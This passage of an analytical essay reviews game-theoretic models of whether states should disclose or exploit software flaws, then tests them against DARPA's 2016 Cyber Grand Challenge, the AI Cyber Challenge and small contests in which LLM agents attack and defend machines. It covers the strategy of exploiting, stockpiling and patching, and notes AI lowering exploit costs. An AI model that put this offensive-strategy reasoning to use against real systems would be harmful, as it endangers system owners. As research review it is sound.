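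Slow patching greatly increases the possible losses after disclosure. If player 1 patched only 10% of its machines per round, a rival with an exploit could take up to 110 points after disclosure instead of 22, as much as in five and a half rounds of attacks on a secret flaw. Disclosure would still be the better choice if the rival was likely to find the flaw soon and could then attack for more than five and a half rounds. If the rival was unlikely to find the flaw, player 1 might do better to keep it secret.

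When players get better at capturing the exploits used against them, attacking is less attractive, because each exploit is more likely to be reused against the attacker. A player that patches faster can disclose vulnerabilities more safely and leaves its rivals fewer machines to attack, with no obvious downside for itself.

### Rewarding disclosure

Another objection is that the model has no reward for disclosure. Bao and colleagues acknowledge this, say that players therefore have no incentive to disclose, and suggest adding a reward for reputation in future work. They overstate the problem, because player 1 in Case I discloses to avoid larger losses. But a state may also want to protect its software companies, citizens or allies, and the model doesn't include that benefit.

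Benkő and Biczók adapt the cyber-hawk game so that a player can share a flaw with its allies and receive a reward *R* between 0 and 1. By their formulas, if its rival always shares, a player that finds the flaw first with probability *p* scores *p*² by attacking and *pR* by sharing. Sharing is better when *R* is greater than *p*, so a smaller reward is enough for a player that is less likely to find the flaw first. If the players are evenly matched and the reward is above one half, mutual sharing is an equilibrium. Sharing differs from disclosure because the allies may use the flaw to attack.

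In *Disclose or Exploit?* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2020), each country chooses whether to exploit a flaw and for how long before disclosing it. The first to disclose gets a reward and ends the exploitation for both. The paper bases several values on a RAND Corporation study of more than 200 zero-day exploits. In the model, finding a flaw takes 200 days on average, and building an exploit takes 22. The first day of exploitation is worth 1 point, and each later day is worth 5% less than the one before. Building an exploit subtracts about 6 points, and disclosure adds about 10.

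With these values, exploiting a flaw forever earns about 20 points, or 14 after costs. A country can do better by exploiting the flaw for a while and then disclosing it, but only if its rival doesn't disclose first. If the country is slow to find flaws, its rival probably will. Chen and colleagues simulated a country that took three times as long as its rival to find flaws, and it did best by disclosing immediately. They suggest that Austria and some Scandinavian countries may be in this position, while the United States, Russia and China may gain more from exploitation.

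The time needed to build an exploit hardly affected their results, because finding the flaw took much longer. Cost mattered more, and when exploits were expensive enough, the best choice was to disclose the flaw immediately. AI could therefore encourage exploitation by making exploits cheaper. The RAND study put the average cost of an exploit at $30,000, compared with about $2,000 for the Windows exploits that Mythos Preview built, although it started from published patches.

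This model has its own serious omission, since a country gains from attacking but loses nothing when its rival attacks it. That removes the main defensive reason for disclosure. The model also leaves out ricochets and attacks after disclosure.

Chen and colleagues built a prototype called DiscX to help bodies such as the US government's review board. Officials enter estimates, such as a flaw's severity and the time needed to build an exploit, and can discuss them with other users. DiscX then calculates whether to exploit the flaw and for how long, which takes about 20 seconds on average. Officials still have to estimate what an attack or a disclosure is worth, and the researchers leave methods for doing that to future work.

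## Testing the model on the Cyber Grand Challenge

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, held the final of the Cyber Grand Challenge in Las Vegas in August 2016. Seven cyber reasoning systems attacked one another and defended themselves for about 95 rounds of at least five minutes each. The organisers gave every system the same 82 programs, which they had written with flaws in them. They introduced the programs over the course of the contest and kept each in use for at least ten rounds.

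In each round, a team's score for a program was

availability × security × evaluation.

*House Rules* (2018) explains the formula, which Price, Zhivich and their colleagues on the paper helped to design. Availability ran from 0 to 1 and measured how well a patched program still worked and performed. Security was 2 if no rival exploited the program in that round and 1 if any did. Evaluation was 1 plus the share of the six rivals that the team exploited. A program that worked perfectly and nobody exploited therefore scored 2, or 4 if the team also exploited all six rivals. In the published totals, these scores are multiplied by 100.

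A team that patched a program scored zero on that program for one round. The organisers meant this penalty to imitate the harm of taking a real service offline. During that round, rivals could download the patched version and look for remaining flaws.

Suppose ten rounds remain and a team has a flawless patch but no exploit of its own. If it patches, it scores 0 in one round and 2 in each of the other nine, for a total of 18. If it doesn't patch, it scores 20 minus one point for every round in which a rival exploits the program. Patching therefore scores higher only if rivals would exploit the unpatched program in more than two rounds. If the patch also reduces availability by 10%, patching scores 16.2, which is higher only if rivals would exploit the unpatched program in at least four rounds.

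### Shellphish's strategy

Shellphish, the third-placed team, came from the computer security lab at UC Santa Barbara. Its founder, Giovanni Vigna, is one of Bao's co-authors on the 2017 paper. In *Cyber Grand Shellphish*, Team Shellphish (2017) called its attack strategy "Total War", meaning that it used every exploit as soon and as often as it could. It saw only one reason to hold back, which was that a victim might steal the exploit. But it couldn't tell from the contest data whether a rival already had an exploit. Bao's model represents this uncertainty as a belief.

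The team's system also patched almost everything. If it had an exploit ready, it waited one round before patching so that the exploit could run first. If a patch reduced performance too much, the system restored the original program and never patched it again.

About 70% of the programs had crashed in the qualifying round, and Team Shellphish assumed that rivals would exploit a similar share in the final, but according to Price and colleagues, teams exploited only 20 of the 82. Shellphish estimated that it lost about 17,000 points to downtime from patching. Fewer than 2% of its patches had caused trouble in earlier tests, but in the final its system had to withdraw 17 of 78, ten because they broke the program and seven because they slowed it down.

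Shellphish exploited 15 programs, more than any other team, and rivals exploited only 12 of Shellphish's programs, the fewest in the contest. It still finished with 254,452 points, behind TECHx with 262,036 and ForAllSecure with 270,042. ForAllSecure's system, Mayhem, was offline for most of the second half and patched only ten programs. It could win because an idle machine still scored 2 for each working program that nobody exploited.

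### Simulating a more strategic team

Bao and colleagues chose Shellphish for their test because the team used exploits immediately, so the contest data reflected its skills well. They called their simulated version of the team Strategic-Shellphish.

The contest didn't fit the model Bao and her colleagues had built, so they had to simplify by merging the six rivals into one player and treating each program as a separate game. The scoring wasn't zero-sum either. A team that exploited one rival gained at most a third of a point if nobody was exploiting its own copy of the program, while the victim lost a whole point. If another team exploited the same victim, the victim lost nothing more. The researchers therefore computed an equilibrium for the current round only, rather than use the full multi-round method.

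It is unclear how this worked for patches. A team that patches scores zero in the round of downtime and benefits only later, so a team whose calculation covered only that round would never patch. Bao and colleagues say that Strategic-Shellphish compared the score lost by patching with expected losses in future rounds, but they don't explain how it estimated those losses, so we can't tell how much of the multi-round model they tested.

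They ran two simulations. In the first, they estimated the parameters from the first 80 rounds and applied the strategy to 11 programs in rounds 80 to 95. The score rose from 38,598.7 to 40,733.3, higher than any real team's score on those programs. Five of the 11 programs scored better and none scored worse.

In the other simulation, they used only the first 15 rounds to estimate the parameters and then simulated the rest of the contest. Shellphish's total score rose from 254,452 to 268,543, which would have moved the team from third place to second and won it $250,000 more. Both simulations improved the score by about 5.5%.

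The only change in play that Bao and colleagues describe is that Strategic-Shellphish withdrew some patches once their effect on availability was known. The real system already did this, but it used a fixed threshold instead of a comparison with expected losses. Restoring the original program caused another round of downtime, and Bao and colleagues don't say whether the simulation deducted it.

### How much the model helped

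Team Shellphish calculated what several simpler strategies would have scored. The table lists these scores along with the result for Strategic-Shellphish.

| Strategy | Points | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Patch almost everything (actual result) | 254,452 | 3rd |
| Do nothing at all | 255,678 | 3rd |
| Attack but never patch | 267,065 | 2nd |
| Strategic-Shellphish | 268,543 | 2nd |
| Patch a program only after attacking it | 271,506 | 1st |

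Never patching achieves about 90% of the improvement that Bao and colleagues report, without any game theory. Their strategy scores only 1,478 points (0.6%) more, a difference too small to mean much because the two teams of researchers calculated their scores differently. In the replays without patches, Team Shellphish assumed that once anyone had exploited a program, Shellphish's copy would remain exploited for as long as the program was in play. This assumption probably makes never patching look worse than it was.

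Patching after attacking does better still, by almost 3,000 points. The comparison is a little unfair to Bao's strategy, since Team Shellphish identified this rule after the contest, while Strategic-Shellphish relied on estimates from the first 15 rounds. The rule rests on reasoning close to Bao's, that a team that uses an exploit should expect its rivals to capture and reuse it. But it might also work simply because a team knows that the programs it can exploit are vulnerable, so it can patch only those and avoid downtime on the rest.

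Price and colleagues similarly argue that, because so few programs were exploited, a team would have scored more by patching only in response to a successful attack. Team Shellphish agreed that this was the best strategy in principle but found such attacks very difficult to detect. It suspected that TECHx had managed it, because TECHx's programs lost the fewest flags (the secret data that proved a successful exploit) even though rivals exploited more of them.

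Bao and colleagues also assumed that the other teams would have made the same moves against Strategic-Shellphish. In a real contest, a team might have held back an exploit because all its rivals had patched, then used it once Strategic-Shellphish withdrew its patch. Team Shellphish thought this unlikely to matter much, since Mayhem had left most of its programs unpatched. But because the simulation fixed the rivals' moves, it can't test an equilibrium, which depends on how they would respond. It shows only that one strategy would have beaten the one Shellphish used.

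Availability scores were also unreliable. Before any team could have patched its programs, Shellphish's averaged 0.982, while the luckiest team's identical programs averaged 0.999. In round 39, one new patch made all of Shellphish's other patched programs appear to slow down, and the system withdrew every patch. Strategic-Shellphish used the same scores to decide which patches to keep, so it could have made the same mistake.

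The contest gives even less evidence about when to attack or stockpile. Price and colleagues point out that attacking carried no penalty. A team could try up to ten times per round against each rival's copy of a program, and some teams launched blind guesses when they had no working exploit. Holding an exploit back could protect it from theft, but the team lost points every round it waited, and the program might soon leave the contest. Shellphish never stockpiled deliberately, so it was convenient for estimating skills but couldn't be used to study stockpiling.

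Patches also worked differently in the contest. In Bao's game, both players can start patching once either discloses a flaw, whereas a contest patch protected only the team that installed it. Rivals could copy the patch, but several teams put back doors in their patched programs to discourage this. Team Shellphish avoided heavy analysis of rivals' patches because the patches could contain code that crashed its tools, and it knew of no team that did such analysis. Patch-based exploit generation therefore seems to have played little part. A bug also stopped Shellphish's system from analysing network traffic after round 15, which left it little chance to capture exploits for ricochet attacks.

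### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's next contest for cyber reasoning systems, the AI Cyber Challenge, ran from 2023 to 2025 and didn't let teams attack each other. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) studied the final, in which seven systems spent about 143 hours analysing real open-source software, such as the network tool Wireshark. The systems used large language models, which didn't exist in 2016.

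Teams could submit four things: an input that triggered a flaw, a patch, a verdict on whether a reported flaw was real, and a bundle linking these. They earned 3 to 6 points for a patch, 1 or 2 for a triggering input, and none for keeping a flaw secret. Teams could affect each other's scores only indirectly, through the organisers' tests of each patch against every team's triggering inputs.

According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems found 54 of the 63 flaws that the organisers had planted and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. On average, each task cost about $152 and teams submitted patches in 45 minutes.

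The main strategic question was when to submit. A submission lost up to half its value as time passed, but inaccurate submissions reduced a team's score. The decision was hardest when a system suspected a flaw that it couldn't trigger, because it had no good way to test its patch. The team Theori waited at least 45 minutes before submitting such patches, while Lacrosse waited until half an hour before the deadline. Theori lost 16.3 points to penalties for inaccuracy, enough to drop it from second place to third.

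Reliability mattered much more. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points, against 219.4 for the runner-up, Trail of Bits. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to stability, since the systems of Trail of Bits, Theori and Lacrosse all largely stopped scoring partway through. A system that stopped submitting in 2025 stopped scoring, whereas Mayhem could go offline in 2016 and still earn points for unexploited programs.

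### Contests between AI agents

Researchers have since made AI agents attack each other in much smaller contests. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (*Cybersecurity AI*, 2025) ran 23 matches of 15 minutes each on Hack The Box, a platform for practising hacking. Each team had one agent to attack and one to defend, all running on Claude Sonnet 4. Both teams defended identical machines. People sometimes had to redirect the agents, so they weren't fully autonomous.

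The agents broke into the rival machine in 28.3% of cases and patched at least one flaw in their own in 54.3%. But they patched a flaw and kept their services fully available in only 23.9% of cases, no better than the success rate for attacks. Defending agents often changed settings unrelated to the flaw and broke something.

Twelve matches were draws. Balassone and colleagues attribute three of the 11 wins to captured flags, but in two of those matches both teams captured a flag worth the same number of points, so availability decided the result and only one match was won by attacking. In their results, 14 of the 21 teams that patched nothing kept full availability, compared with 11 of the 25 that patched. This difference could be chance, and the machines varied in difficulty, but it is consistent with Shellphish's experience in 2016.

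The experiment measures skill, because every team always attacked and defended at the same time and no agent had to decide whether to hold an exploit back. The same is true of *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025), which set different models against each other in 20-minute matches. Attacks rarely succeeded in those matches either.

In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) came closer to isolating the effect of strategy. All their teams used the same model, alias1, but only some received game-theoretic advice. To produce it, a language model turned the agents' logs into a map of possible attack paths. A program then calculated an equilibrium for a game in which an attacker moves along a path and a defender chooses where to look, and the language model summarised the result for the agents. The table shows the percentages of matches won and lost in two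 challenges. The remaining matches were draws.

| Team | Opponent | Cowsay: won / lost | Pingpong: won / lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only attacker advised | No advice | 33.3 / 42.9 | 19.0 / 23.8 |
| Only defender advised | No advice | 57.1 / 28.6 | 25.0 / 15.0 |
| Both advised separately | No advice | 52.9 / 23.5 | 13.6 / 31.8 |
| Both advised, sharing information | No advice | 38.1 / 33.3 | 52.4 / 28.6 |
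| Both advised, sharing information | Both advised separately | 55.0 / 15.0 | 42.9 / 14.3 |

The researchers conclude that advising only the attacker doesn't help, that advising the defender does, and that shared advice works best. They suspect that advised attackers fixed on one path and were slow to switch when it stopped working.

Most of these differences are too small to support such conclusions. The paper reports 25 matches for each pairing, but no number of wins out of 25 equals 33.3%, and the percentages instead fit totals of 17 to 22 matches. If those totals are right, the team with shared advice beat the unadvised team by 8 wins to 7 in Cowsay and 11 to 6 in Pingpong. Its record against the separately advised team, 20 wins to 6 over both challenges, is much harder to attribute to chance. But its agents also shared their working context, which no unadvised team did, so the benefit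 may have come from better communication rather than game theory. Both challenges were also rated "very easy". Most of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which sells alias1.

The advice concerned where to attack or look for an intruder. It didn't cover Bao's question of whether to attack, patch or stockpile.

An equilibrium strategy may also be a poor guide to playing against AI agents. *Can LLMs effectively provide game-theoretic-based scenarios for cybersecurity?* (2025) tested several language models in simulated security games and found biases that made them depart from game-theoretic predictions. A player could do better against such a rival by learning how it behaves and exploiting its mistakes.
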